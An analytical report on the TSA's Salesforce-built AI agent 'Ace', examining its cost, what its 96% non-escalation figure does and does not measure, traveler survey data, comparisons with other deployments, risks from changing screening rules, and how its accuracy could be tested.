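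The contract is worth up to $53.1 million. If it runs for five years, as many federal service contracts do, that is $10.6 million a year, or about $183,000 for each of the 58 employees, including equipment, management and profit. At that rate, the projected saving would equal about 20 jobs. Even that is about a third of the staff, so the projection probably includes employees elsewhere or hiring the TSA expects to avoid.

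The contract also has a fixed price. If Ace reduces calls and emails, the contractor may need fewer people and could cut jobs in Kentucky. The TSA would still pay the same amount unless the price depends on volume or the agency renegotiates.

### What Ace might cost

Salesforce has published two main prices for agents that serve the public. When it released Agentforce in October 2024, it charged $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as searching a collection of documents or updating a record. Customers pay for actions with credits, which cost $500 per 100,000. A standard action uses 20 credits.

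The difference is large for simple questions. Answering the power-bank question might take two searches, one for the carry-on rule and one for the size limit. That would cost $0.20 if priced per action and $2 if priced per conversation. The two prices are equal at 20 actions, far more than most packing questions should need.

For 100,000 conversations a month, the list prices give these totals:

| Pricing method | Per conversation | Per month | Per year |
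|---|---|---|---|
| By the conversation | $2.00 | $200,000 | $2.4 million |
| By the action, 1 each | $0.10 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| By the action, 3 each | $0.30 | $30,000 | $360,000 |
| By the action, 10 each | $1.00 | $100,000 | $1.2 million |

The TSA's real price may be quite different. Large customers negotiate discounts, and Salesforce can include credits in a broader agreement. Government Cloud can cost more than the commercial version, and a reseller adds its own margin. Salesforce may also count conversations differently for billing than it does in its press release. Besides the software, the TSA has to pay to set up the agent, test it and keep its documents up to date.

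Federal spending records show how much the TSA pays for Salesforce licenses overall. *Contract Award*, a listing on the government contracting site OrangeSlices AI, shows a $15.6 million order covering September 19, 2025, to August 11, 2026. Six companies bid, and the order went to Blue Tech, a reseller. OrangeSlices AI listed the previous year's order at $16.5 million for a period about a month longer.

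Neither listing mentions Ace, and the TSA uses Salesforce for other work. The newer order cost about 4% more per day, or roughly $700,000 more over a full year. The extra money could include an AI agent at the per-action price, but it could also reflect an ordinary price increase. The newer order ended a month before Salesforce announced Ace, so a later order or an extension must cover the licenses since then.

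The TSA has bought contact center services separately. OrangeSlices AI lists a $5.1 million award to Systems Integration, Inc., the only bidder, for the division that handles civil rights and traveler engagement. That division appears to be part of the office where Niki French, the TSA official who spoke about Ace, works. The award description doesn't mention AI, so the award is probably for people and phone systems.

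商傳媒 reports that Ace should cut the cost of an interaction by more than 90%, as well as saving the $11 million. At current volume, Ace would handle 3.6 million conversations in three years, so the labor saving is about $3 per conversation. The list price of $2 per conversation would use up two-thirds of that. Under per-action pricing, a conversation with three actions would cost $0.30, a tenth of the saving, which fits the 90% claim much better.

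However, an answer from a person probably costs more than $3. According to its surveys, the Contact Center served about 541,000 people by phone and email in the year to June 2023. If the contract costs $10.6 million a year, that works out to nearly $20 per person. Using the TSA's broader count of almost 2 million contacts, the figure is about $5 per contact, but that count may include callers who only heard recorded information.

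To save $3.7 million a year at those costs, Ace would have to prevent roughly 190,000 to 730,000 contacts with staff out of 1.2 million conversations. This is possible, but Salesforce's experience suggests a lower number. Salesforce had just over 170,000 fewer support cases alongside its 3 million AI conversations, or one fewer case for every 17 or 18 conversations. At that rate, Ace would prevent about 68,000 contacts a year and save at most $1.4 million.

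The true rate could be higher, because Salesforce was gaining customers at the same time and its caseload would otherwise have grown. Still, many people will ask a chatbot questions they would never have phoned about. Those conversations may help travelers, but they don't save the TSA any labor.

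## What the 100,000 conversations and the 96% count

The 100,000 figure counts monthly conversations, and the 96% is most likely the share of inquiries that Ace doesn't pass to a person. Even if both are accurate, they don't show how many travelers got a correct answer. Neither Salesforce nor the TSA has published that number.

### The volume in proportion

Ace's monthly total works out to about 3,300 conversations a day, or a little over two new conversations a minute if they are spread evenly around the clock. A large team of people could handle that many, but it would need night shifts.

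Ace has about 110 conversations per 100,000 passengers, or one for every 900. By comparison, the TSA (2024) counted 18,687 complaints from the public in October 2024, or 25.2 per 100,000 passengers. People therefore consult Ace more than four times as often as they complained to the agency that month, but the great majority of passengers do neither.

The TSA's website gets much more traffic than Ace. TSA's *2024 HISP CX Action Plan* (2024), the customer service plan in which the agency promised a virtual assistant for the site, reported an average of 4.5 million visitors a month. If every Ace conversation started there, about one visitor in 45 would be using it.

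Ace's volume looks larger compared with the TSA's other staffed and automated services. In its review of 2023, the TSA (2024) said AskTSA had responded to three million questions, typically within two minutes, and put the Contact Center's total at two million. For 2024, the TSA (2025) reported three million AskTSA inquiries and 2.2 million calls and emails. At 100,000 conversations a month, Ace would handle 1.2 million a year, equal to 23% of that combined 5.2 million, or 40% of the AskTSA inquiries alone.

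These percentages are rough because the TSA's units keep changing. It called the three million that AskTSA handled "questions" one year and "inquiries" the next, while the 2024 plan lists only 2.1 million "contacts" for the social media team. Text messages could explain the difference, since the three million includes them and the agency has described the 2.1 million as contacts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. People may also ask more than one question per contact. If that explained the whole difference, the average contact would contain about 1.4 questions, and at that rate Ace's 100,000 conversations would contain about 140,000.

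The Contact Center's numbers vary even more. Its surveys show about 541,000 people served in a year when the TSA reported almost 2 million contacts. Ace has more than twice the Contact Center's traffic if the first figure is the right comparison, or a little over half if the second is.

### What counts as one conversation

Salesforce hasn't published its definition of a conversation for Ace. Reasonable definitions include every chat window a traveler opens, or only those in which the traveler sends a message. The first would count people who opened the window by accident, and even the second would count someone who typed "hi" and then found the answer elsewhere.

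The end of a conversation is harder to define, especially by text message, where there is no chat window to close. If a traveler asks about sunscreen in the morning and a stroller that afternoon, the messages would count as two conversations if the software ends a conversation after an hour of silence, but as one if it waits a day. Changing that setting could raise or lower the monthly total even if the same number of people used Ace.

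One traveler can also have several conversations before a trip, so Ace probably helps fewer than 100,000 people a month. But one conversation can help a whole family, since usually only one member needs to ask about something like baby food.

### The formula behind the 96%

The non-escalation rate is the share of cases that never pass to a person. If N is the number of all cases and E is the number passed to a person, the rate is:

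(N − E) ÷ N

If the 96% applies to all 100,000 conversations, E is 4,000 a month, or about 130 a day. The formula uses only the number of cases and the number of transfers, so it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

However, Robles's article gives the volume in conversations and the rate in inquiries. Suppose a traveler asks about liquids, then about a laptop, then about a missing PreCheck mark, and Ace transfers only the last question. Ace would have handled two of the three inquiries without a transfer, a rate of 67%, but the rate would be 0% if counted by conversation.

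Counting inquiries instead of conversations can shift the overall rate by a few percentage points. Suppose the 100,000 conversations contain 150,000 inquiries, and Ace passes 4% of the inquiries, or 6,000, to staff. If each of those came from a different conversation, 6,000 of the 100,000 conversations would reach a person, and the rate by conversation would be 94%. Staff would have 6,000 cases, rather than the 4,000 you get by taking 4% of the conversations.

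The word "routine" makes a bigger difference because, according to 商傳媒, the 96% is a share of routine questions only. If 80,000 of the monthly conversations were routine (an invented number), Ace would handle 96% of them, or 76,800, without staff. If the other 20,000 all went to staff, the rate for all conversations would be about 77%, and staff would receive 23,200 cases a month instead of the 4,000 they would receive if the 96% applied to all conversations. An agency would need many more employees for the larger workload.

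The TSA's own target was also limited to common questions. In the 2024 plan, the agency said that live chat and the virtual assistant together would address 80% of them "more quickly and thoroughly". Ace's 96% can't be compared directly with this target, because the target included chats with employees and could have meant 80% of the kinds of question people ask rather than 80% of conversations. Those two measures could differ, since an assistant that covered only the 50 most common topics might still handle most conversations.

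"Resolved" probably just means "not transferred", but Salesforce could be using a stricter definition. Robles's summary says that Ace "resolved" the inquiries "without human escalation", which could mean that Salesforce tested for both. For example, it might count an inquiry as resolved only if the traveler clicked "yes" when asked whether the answer helped, or if a language model read the conversation and judged it complete. Some of the remaining 4% would then be failures that never reached staff, and E would be below 4,000. But Salesforce would have good reason to advertise such evidence, and neither Robles's summary nor 商傳媒 mentions any.

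### What the other 96,000 conversations can contain

On that reading, 96,000 conversations a month end without a transfer. Many surely end well. For example, a traveler might ask whether a sandwich can go through security, read that it can, and put the phone away. The log would show only the question and the answer.

A wrong answer can leave the same log as a correct one, because the traveler has no reason to object and may write "thanks". The traveler discovers the mistake at the airport, if at all, and is unlikely to go back and tell Ace.

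Other travelers give up. They may not understand the reply, may not have a detail Ace asks for, or may put the phone away when the line moves. Some ask about things outside Ace's subjects, such as a delayed flight, and leave when it can't help. None of them reach a person, so they all count toward the 96%.

Some travelers call the TSA after messaging Ace. The Contact Center's records would show a new call, and Ace's would show a conversation that ended without a transfer. To link the two, the TSA would need something like a phone number, which it would have for a text message but perhaps not for an anonymous web chat.

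A traveler who calls the TSA after using Ace may still have received a good answer. The Partnership for Public Service reported that many people already call the agency to confirm what they have read on its website. Travelers may well do the same with an AI agent, particularly if they have heard that chatbots make things up. The call is sensible from their point of view, but it costs the agency as much as if Ace hadn't answered.

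The following example divides up a month of conversations. Every number in it is invented except the total and the 4,000 transfers, a figure calculated by assuming that the 96% applies to conversations.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Ace answered correctly and completely, and the traveler needed nothing more | 70,000 |
| Ace answered correctly and completely, but the traveler phoned to confirm | 4,000 |
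| Ace gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and the traveler didn't notice | 8,000 |
| The traveler gave up without an answer | 9,000 |
| The traveler gave up and then phoned or emailed the TSA | 5,000 |
| Ace passed the conversation to staff | 4,000 |

The non-escalation rate in this example is 96%. A conversation counts as a verified resolution if someone has shown that Ace answered the traveler's question correctly and completely. If reviewers checked every conversation in the example, they would find that Ace had resolved 74,000, or 74%. Staff would deal with 13,000 of the travelers in some way, so 87% would never need an employee.

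If only 3,000 of the 96,000 conversations went wrong, verified resolution would be 93%, close to the 96% figure. If many more did, it could fall below half. The 96% is only an upper limit on the share of conversations Ace resolved by itself.

Improving the agent could lower its non-escalation rate. Suppose the TSA taught Ace to recognize 3,000 of the 8,000 questions it was getting wrong and transfer them to a person. More travelers would get correct answers, but the rate would drop from 96% to 93%. A designer could also raise the rate by hiding the option to talk to a person, or by making travelers ask for it three times, which would annoy them. There is no evidence that the TSA or Salesforce did this, but the possibility is a good reason not to judge an agent, or pay its vendor, by this number alone.

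### How nights without staff could raise the rate

If Ace relies on AskTSA's live staff, it can't transfer conversations to a person between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time, which is 14 hours of the day. A traveler who asked for a person at 10 p.m. wouldn't get one, and unless the software recorded the request as an escalation, the conversation would count as one that Ace handled without a transfer.

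To see how much this could matter, suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 conversations take place while staff are working and 40,000 while they are not. That split is invented, though a large evening share is plausible because people often pack the night before a flight. If all 4,000 transfers happen during staffed hours, the daytime escalation rate is:

4,000 ÷ 60,000 = 6.7%

The daytime non-escalation rate would then be 93.3%. If travelers need a person just as often at night, about 2,700 nighttime conversations should have gone to staff but couldn't. The published rate would still be 96%, although travelers could manage without a person in only 93.3% of conversations.

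How the software counts those travelers depends on what the agent does with them. Salesforce says the agent at the Texas Department of Public Safety offers to open a case when no live staff are available, collects the person's details in a form, and confirms that a representative will follow up. An employee eventually does the work, so it would be fair to count the case as an escalation, but a system that counts only live transfers would miss it.

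The TSA's telephone staff work later than AskTSA's. If Ace tells a traveler at 7 p.m. Eastern time to call them, the traveler may be talking to an employee five minutes later, and again the conversation might not be logged as a transfer. The TSA could address these problems by publishing a separate rate for staffed hours. If that rate were also 96%, the lack of AskTSA staff at night would have little effect on the overall figure.

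### Why an agency would still want the number

Despite these problems, the non-escalation rate is sensible to track. It takes almost no extra work, since the software already records every transfer. It also covers every conversation, while a team checking answers by hand might get through a few hundred a week, and a survey covers only the people willing to fill it in.

A contact center manager can also use the 96% rate to estimate how much work is coming. A drop from 96% to 94% would look small, but it would raise transfers from 4,000 to 6,000 a month, an increase of 50%. A sudden drop could also mean that something had broken, or that the TSA had changed a rule and travelers were confused about it.

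The rate is less useful for measuring how much work Ace saves, because the cases it transfers are usually longer. If an employee needs 2 minutes for a packing question and 15 minutes for a transferred case, the 96,000 conversations Ace doesn't transfer would have taken employees 192,000 minutes, and the 4,000 it does transfer would take 60,000. The transferred 4% of conversations would then make up 24% of the work.

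The 96% figure is plausible for this job. Many people who contact the TSA want to know whether they can bring a particular item, and the agency already publishes the answer for hundreds of items. Some questions are as tricky as the one about the power bank, but a great many are about simple things like toothpaste, and the reply is often one sentence long. Most people who read a one-sentence answer and leave have probably got what they wanted.

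The 96% rate would be much more informative with a baseline from AskTSA, the older assistant. AskTSA already answered travelers with prepared text, and its typical response time of two minutes for three million questions suggests that software sent many of the replies. If AskTSA passed 10% of its conversations to staff, Ace has cut transfers by more than half. If it passed on 5%, Ace has hardly changed the staff's workload, though it may have changed the quality of the answers. The TSA presumably knows AskTSA's transfer rate, but it hasn't published it alongside Ace's.

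### What travelers said when the TSA asked them

The TSA can find out more directly whether it resolved an inquiry by asking the person who made it. The Contact Center's surveys included a question on this, and the agency's quarterly reports on a U.S. Government site give these average scores for it, apparently out of 5. The response counts are for the whole survey.

| Quarter | Email score | Email responses | Phone score | Phone responses |
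|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2021 | 2.6 | 994 | Not reported | 8,387 |
| July to September 2021 | 2.5 | 330 | 4.4 | 9,527 |
| October to December 2021 | 2.4 | 245 | 4.3 | 8,315 |

The last row is the first quarter of the government's 2022 fiscal year. An employee answered every message to the email service that quarter, so a count of transfers would have shown no failures. Yet those answers scored only 2.4 for resolving the inquiry, so a count of closed cases can miss whether inquiries were resolved.

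Phone callers were much happier than people who emailed, although resolution was among their lowest scores too. The TSA looked into the gap and reported finding no definite cause. One likely cause is that a caller can clarify a question and get a better answer in seconds, while someone using email has to write again and wait. Ace answers in writing but allows immediate follow-up, so its score could resemble that of either phone or email.

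From 2022 on, the TSA's reports no longer gave the score for resolving the inquiry. Most gave the average, lowest and highest scores across all the questions, and some also gave phone callers' score for how easily they understood the response. From April to June 2023, email scores ranged from 3.1 to 3.8, so the email score for resolving the inquiry must have been at least 3.1, clearly up from 2.4. Phone scores ranged from 4.3 to 4.9, so the phone score for resolving the inquiry had not fallen.

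Some of the improvement in email scores may have come from a change in the survey. Until late 2021, the TSA invited one in four people who emailed to take the survey, and in the quarter with the 2.4 score, less than 3% of those invited responded. The TSA then began inviting everyone and checking that the invitations were going out. By the spring of 2023, 17% of those invited were responding. The additional respondents may have been less angry than the few who responded before, which would have raised the scores even if the emails were no better.

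Voluntary surveys can misstate satisfaction when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose an agent satisfies 80% of its 100,000 users, and 10% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied users respond to a survey. The survey would get 8,000 satisfied and 4,000 dissatisfied responses, and would show 67% satisfaction instead of 80%. Collecting more responses doesn't remove the error if the two groups keep responding at different rates.

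An average score also can't be converted to a percentage and compared with Ace's 96%. A score of 4.3 could mean that 82.5% of callers gave a 5 and the rest gave a 1, so more than one in six got no help. It could also mean that 70% gave a 4 and 30% gave a 5, and nobody was unhappy.

The TSA has since rewritten its surveys, and the new versions use fewer scales. The phone survey asks callers to press 1 for yes or 2 for no in response to the statement "The call addressed my need," so the results can be reported as a percentage. If the TSA put the same statement to Ace's users, the percentage answering yes would be a much closer measure of resolution than the figure Salesforce announced.

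The new AskTSA survey is less suitable because the TSA can't calculate a clean resolution rate from its answers. It first asks about overall satisfaction, then asks for a thumbs up or down on whether the experience increased the person's trust in the TSA's ability to keep air travel safe. People can then tick boxes to explain their choice, and "The interaction addressed my need" is one of four boxes for those who chose thumbs up. A traveler who learned that she could bring her knitting needles might be satisfied but see no connection with the safety of air travel. She would then have to choose thumbs down, where the boxes list only problems.

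TSA's *Request for Approval under the "Generic Clearance for Improving Customer Experience"* describes how the agency planned to offer the surveys. AskTSA employees would send one to everyone who contacted the service directly, as far as each platform allowed, and the TSA expected 30,000 respondents from social media and text messages. On the website, a pop-up would go to 30% of users who clicked on or viewed more than 10 pages, so someone who opened a chat, asked one question and left would not see it. The request also requires the agency to warn readers of published survey summaries not to generalize the results beyond the people who responded.

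The request names Niki French, the TSA official who spoke about Ace, as the survey's developer, so the office behind Ace knows how to ask travelers whether it met their needs. The request doesn't mention an AI agent. The office may have left Ace's users out of the survey, or it may already be asking them and have chosen not to publish the results.

Even a perfect survey would measure only what travelers believe. A traveler who believed a confidently worded wrong answer would press 1 for yes. To find those cases, a person or a program would have to compare the answers with the TSA's rules.

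### How other Salesforce customers compare

Salesforce has published similar figures for other AI agents. Ace's is the highest of these five:

| Where the agent works | Reported rate | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| TSA (Ace) | 96% | What to pack and what to expect at screening |
| Heathrow Airport | 90% | Finding things in the airport, waiting times |
| Salesforce's own help service | 85% | Problems with business software |
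| Engine, a business travel company | 50% | Hotel, flight and car bookings |
| Southwest Airlines | 45% | Travel questions and flight changes |

The order mostly follows the difficulty of the work. The two agents at the top mainly give out information. Heathrow's can direct a passenger to the nearest phone charging station, and it has nothing more to do once the passenger reads the answer. Salesforce's *Agentforce Takes Flight at Heathrow* (2025) says the agent "Resolves 90% of Queries", where "resolves" means that it didn't transfer the chat to a person.

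The two agents at the bottom work for companies that sell travel. A customer whose flight is canceled may need a new flight, a refund and a hotel, and the agent has to find the booking, apply the fare rules and avoid charging the wrong card. Southwest's 45% covers more than 2 million interactions, so it isn't the result of a small trial. Salesforce's *Engine Powers Seamless Travel Experiences with Agentforce and Slack* reports that Engine's agent, Eva, handles half of chat cases without a person, "from routine to complex". Engine has 800,000 support cases a year. Its figure includes complex cases, which 商傳媒's version of the Ace figure leaves out.

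The mix of requests alone could produce the whole range of rates in the table. Suppose the same software keeps 97% of questions that need only information and 30% of requests to change a booking. Its rate would be 96%, like Ace's, if 98% of requests were information questions, and 45%, like that of Southwest's agent, if 22% were. These shares are invented, but they show that the table isn't evidence that the TSA's agent is twice as good as Southwest's, which may even be the more capable of the two.

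Engine also reported that its average support time per traveler fell by 15%, much less than the 50% figure for chat cases might suggest. Chat is only one way to contact the company, and the cases an agent can finish alone tend to be short. The TSA would probably see the same pattern if it measured its employees' time.

Some of the spread also comes from differing definitions, most clearly in the figures for Salesforce's own help service. Salesforce gives a resolution rate of 85%, while Tectonic, the consultancy that wrote about the site, says only 5 to 8% of conversations go to live support. If both are right and refer to the same period, 92 to 95% of conversations never reach a person, and 7 to 10% of the total are neither resolved nor transferred. Those would be the customers who gave up or didn't get a useful answer.

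So Salesforce seems to use a stricter meaning of "resolved" for its own customers than "not transferred". If Ace's 96% is based on the looser meaning and Ace has the same gap between the two rates, its stricter rate would be 86 to 89%, about level with Salesforce's help service and slightly below Heathrow's published figure. This estimate is rough, since people with a software problem may give up more often than people with a question about shampoo.

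Salesforce also announced the figures at different times, Heathrow's in June 2025 and Ace's 15 months later, and language models improved a great deal in between. Better software could explain some of the six-point difference, and Heathrow's agent may have a higher rate today. Salesforce decides which customers' results to publicize, so its weakest deployments are probably missing from the list. Still, it advertised 45% and 50%, and these lower figures make it easier to believe that the 96% is a real count of something.

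## How accurate the answers are, and how that could be tested

Neither the TSA nor Salesforce appears to have released an accuracy test of Ace, and no journalist or traveler seems to have put a set of questions to it and published the results. If 96,000 conversations a month end without a transfer, an error rate of 1% would mean 960 bad answers, and 15% would mean 14,400.

### Rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

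The TSA has changed several of its best-known rules since the spring of 2025, and old versions of its guidance are easy to find. An AI agent that retrieves an outdated version can give a wrong answer that matches its source.

REAL ID has the longest history of outdated documents. Congress passed the law in 2005, but the government kept postponing full enforcement at airports. On a web page archived in 2017, the TSA told travelers that ID requirements would change on January 22, 2018. An information sheet from the TSA (2020) gives the date as October 1, 2020, and TSA's *Four Tips To Remember When Checking Your ID At Airport Security* (2018) gives October 1, 2021. Enforcement began on May 7, 2025.

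The *Four Tips* post is dated August 2018, when the deadline was still October 2020. Someone must have edited it after the government moved the deadline to 2021, but not after the deadline moved again. So neither a document's date nor a past update reliably shows how current it is.

The rules for people who arrive without an accepted ID have changed too. In May 2025, the TSA explained on its ID page that an officer might confirm such a traveler's identity by asking for details like a name and address, and it mentioned no fee. On November 20, 2025, the TSA published a notice setting an $18 fee for a new version of this check. Less than two weeks later, it renamed the check TSA Confirm.ID and raised the fee to $45. According to the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE, 2025), the new fee would apply from February 1, 2026, and cover 10 days of travel.

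Suppose a traveler now asks, "My license isn't a REAL ID and I don't have a passport. Can I still fly?" The answer depends on which document the agent finds:

| Document | Likely answer | Effect on the traveler |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 information sheet | You have needed a REAL ID or another accepted ID since October 2020 | Wrong date, but the license is indeed not enough |
| May 2025 ID page | An officer may be able to confirm your identity | Arrives without having paid |
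| November 2025 notice | You can pay $18 for an identity check | Expects to pay $27 too little |
| December 2025 notice | You can pay $45 for an identity check, which may not succeed | Can pay in advance or look for another ID |

The oldest document does the least harm because its deadline has long passed. The ID page from May 2025 is more dangerous because most of it is still correct, so an employee skimming the database for outdated material could easily leave it in.

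A traveler who relies on that page could miss a flight. Bangor International Airport's *$45 Fee Option for Air Travelers Without a REAL ID*, a copy of a TSA press release, warns that the process can take up to 30 minutes and that people who haven't paid beforehand face additional delays. WHYY's *U.S. air travelers without REAL IDs will be charged a $45 fee* adds that the fee is non-refundable and that the TSA may still turn away people whose identity it can't verify.

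An agent that gives the right price can still leave out the 10-day limit. A couple without accepted IDs who fly out on the 1st and back on the 15th would each have to pay twice, for a total of $180 instead of $90.

The newest document can be the wrong one for a traveler's flight date. For about two months after the December notice, the $45 fee was official but not yet in force. On January 25, a traveler asking about a January 28 flight needed the old rule, while someone flying on February 3 needed the new one. The agent therefore needs the flight date as well as today's date. Developers can give each document start and end dates and have the agent search only the documents that cover the day of travel.

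Shoes are a simpler case. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the rule that made most passengers take their shoes off. TravelPulse's *TSA Looking To Private Sector to Continue Changing Air Travel* described the change as part of a wider review of the checkpoint. The old rule had lasted almost 20 years, so it appears in many web pages and travel guides, and probably in the training data of every language model. An agent that repeats it does most travelers very little harm. They might wear slip-on shoes for no reason, but someone who can't easily bend down might worry about the checkpoint or arrange help they don't need.

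An agent can also overstate the new rule by saying that travelers will never have to take their shoes off. Officers can still ask a passenger to remove shoes for extra screening.

All these changes came before the summer of 2026, when Ace was already answering travelers. The TSA may have corrected its database before then, and there is no evidence that Ace has made any of these mistakes. But the rules are still changing. Five days before Salesforce announced Ace, CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported that the agency might soon relax its liquids rule for some people.

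### Exceptions, airports and the officer's decision

The liquids rule limits most liquid containers in carry-on bags to 3.4 ounces (100 milliliters). Passengers can bring larger amounts of medically necessary liquids, breast milk and baby formula if they declare them to the officer. 商傳媒 gives liquids and medical devices as the two sample topics for Ace, so questions that involve both are probably common.

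An agent that misses the medical exception to the limit on carry-on liquids might tell a traveler that a 12-ounce bottle of liquid medicine isn't allowed through the checkpoint. The traveler might then leave it at home or pack it in a checked bag, which could arrive a day late. That traveler would be worse off than one who never asked, and the TSA probably wouldn't learn of the mistake, because no officer at the checkpoint would have seen the bottle.

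According to its May 2025 page on identification, the TSA accepted IDs for up to two years after they expired but didn't accept temporary driver's licenses. A traveler who had just renewed an expired license might therefore have been better off showing the old card than the temporary paper one. The TSA also didn't require ID from children under 18 on domestic flights, so an agent that applied the adult rule to a 16-year-old could send a family to the motor vehicle office unnecessarily.

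The correct answer to some questions varies by airport, or even by lane. Newer checkpoints have computed tomography (CT) scanners, which give officers a three-dimensional image of a bag, and passengers in those lanes can usually leave laptops and liquids packed. In older lanes, passengers often have to take them out. If an AI agent tells everyone to leave their laptops in their bags, some will have to unpack in line and lose a minute or two.

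The proposed change to the water bottle rule would make this harder. *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* (Margolis, 2026) reported that it would apply to PreCheck members at airports with advanced CT scanners. *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) described it as part of new PreCheck lanes the agency was about to introduce. CBS News reported that the 3.4-ounce limit on other liquids would remain.

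If the TSA adopts the change, the answer to "Can I bring a full water bottle?" will depend on whether the traveler has PreCheck and which airport they are leaving from, so it could differ between the outbound and return flights. The agent would have to ask about both conditions or state them in its answer. Until then the answer is still no for most people, and an agent that treated a news report about the proposal as a rule would give wrong answers. Some travelers might lose only a bottle of water, but one who assumed that the change also covered other drinks could lose an expensive bottle of wine.

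What happens at the checkpoint is useful evidence about Ace's answers, but it isn't a reliable way to grade them. The TSA tells travelers that the officer there decides whether an item can go through. An officer might stop an allowed item because it looks unusual on the scanner or because the passenger has altered it, so a traveler can lose an item even when Ace gave the correct rule. Ace can also say that a prohibited item is allowed, and the officer might not notice the item.

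### How similar systems have performed

Like Ace, New York City's MyCity chatbot drew on official pages, in this case the city's pages for businesses. In *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), Colin Lecher of The Markup found that it told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city. Journalists chose the questions, so the investigation doesn't give an error rate, and the language model was much weaker than current ones. But it does show that access to official documents doesn't guarantee accurate answers. The city kept the chatbot running, and in early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

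The Alaska court system tested its own chatbot before releasing it. The chatbot answers questions about probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's property, and its developers limited it to the court's documents. NBC News reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) that an early version still suggested getting help from a law school in Alaska, though the state has none. The team started with 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers by hand took too long.

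A 16-question test can catch an obvious fault, but it is too small to measure an error rate. A chatbot that gets 10% of questions wrong still has a 19% chance (0.9^16) of correctly answering all 16 questions in a random sample. The TSA has a larger staff and more traffic than the Alaska courts, so it has less reason to settle for such a small test.

Researchers also test customer-service agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025), built by Salesforce's own researchers, tests AI agents on 19 types of business task in a simulated company with invented customer records. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they got all the information in one message, but only 35% when they had to get it through a conversation. Agents often failed because they didn't ask for a missing detail.

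Those scores are from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Many of the tasks also required searching sales records, which Ace doesn't need to do. The gap between the two scores is still relevant, because travelers leave out details too. An agent that can answer "Can I pack a 20,000 mAh power bank?" may do worse when the traveler writes "Can I bring my charger?"

Another well-known benchmark, tau-bench, comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested has to help the customer while following a written policy. The software then compares the final state of a database, such as a list of flight bookings, with the correct one. In the original *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues found that the best agents completed fewer than half the tasks.

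Tau-bench also measures consistency. Its score "pass^k" is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent answers a particular question correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of being right eight times in a row is:

0.9⁸ = 0.43

Thousands of travelers ask Ace nearly the same thing, so a TSA employee who tries a question once and gets a good answer hasn't shown that the next traveler will get a good answer too.

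Scores on the second version of the benchmark rose quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model had completed 98.7% of the tasks that involve helping a phone company's customers with technical problems. Sierra then made the tasks harder. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), Shi and colleagues had agents search about 700 related documents from a fictional bank and use what they found to change customers' accounts. The best model completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Newer models have come out since, so that score is probably well out of date.

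*τ-Knowledge* is the most relevant of these benchmarks because the agent has to find the right policy among many similar ones. But its tasks can require several documents and a series of correct account changes, and a single mistake fails the task. Most of Ace's questions need one or two passages and a short reply. An agent could do poorly on this benchmark and still answer nearly all packing questions correctly, so these scores can't be converted into an accuracy rate for Ace.

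### Who answers for a wrong reply

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discounted bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's website didn't allow people to apply after they had traveled, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

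The ruling doesn't bind the TSA, since it came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and concerned a private company. US law also makes it much harder to recover money from the federal government for bad advice. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem, wrong information from a government agency, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him an outdated form with a limit that Congress had since changed. Relying on it, he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Court ruled that he couldn't recover them because the Constitution doesn't allow payments from the Treasury that Congress hasn't authorized.

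That case was about a statutory benefit, so it wouldn't directly settle a claim over a missed flight. Still, a traveler who misses a flight because of a wrong answer from Ace will probably have to bear the cost. An airline that loses such cases has a financial reason to check its chatbot. The TSA has less of one, so it would need other reasons to check Ace.

### A test the TSA could run

The TSA could measure Ace's accuracy with records it presumably already has. Employees who know the rules could grade the answers in a random sample of conversations that Ace didn't transfer. The sample has to be random because a review of complaints alone would miss every traveler who never discovered the mistake.

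Graders should judge each answer by the rules in force on the day of the conversation, or on the flight date if the traveler gave one. They would need a dated copy of the TSA's guidance, because a reviewer who checks a January answer against the website in March could mark a correct answer wrong. Ideally, graders would also write their own answer before reading Ace's, since a fluent reply can make a missing exception hard to notice.

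Two experts should grade each conversation separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If graders often disagree about the same question, the TSA's guidance is probably unclear, and rewriting it would help travelers and employees as well as improve Ace's answers. Graders also need a rule for questions with missing details. If the answer depends on the airport and the traveler didn't name one, Ace should have asked which airport or covered the different cases, and a guess should count as an error even if it was right.

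A single error rate would treat a needless warning about shoes like a missed flight, so the graders should also record how serious each error is. The scale could look like this:

| Severity | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Ace says to take off shoes in a lane that doesn't require it | Slight inconvenience |
| Moderate | Ace gives the identity check fee as $18 | An unexpected $27 |
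| Serious | Ace says liquid medicine over 3.4 ounces can't go in a carry-on bag | Travels without the medicine |
| Serious | Ace says a license that isn't a REAL ID is enough | Pays $45 or misses the flight |
| Serious | Ace allows a power bank in a checked bag | A fire risk for everyone on board |

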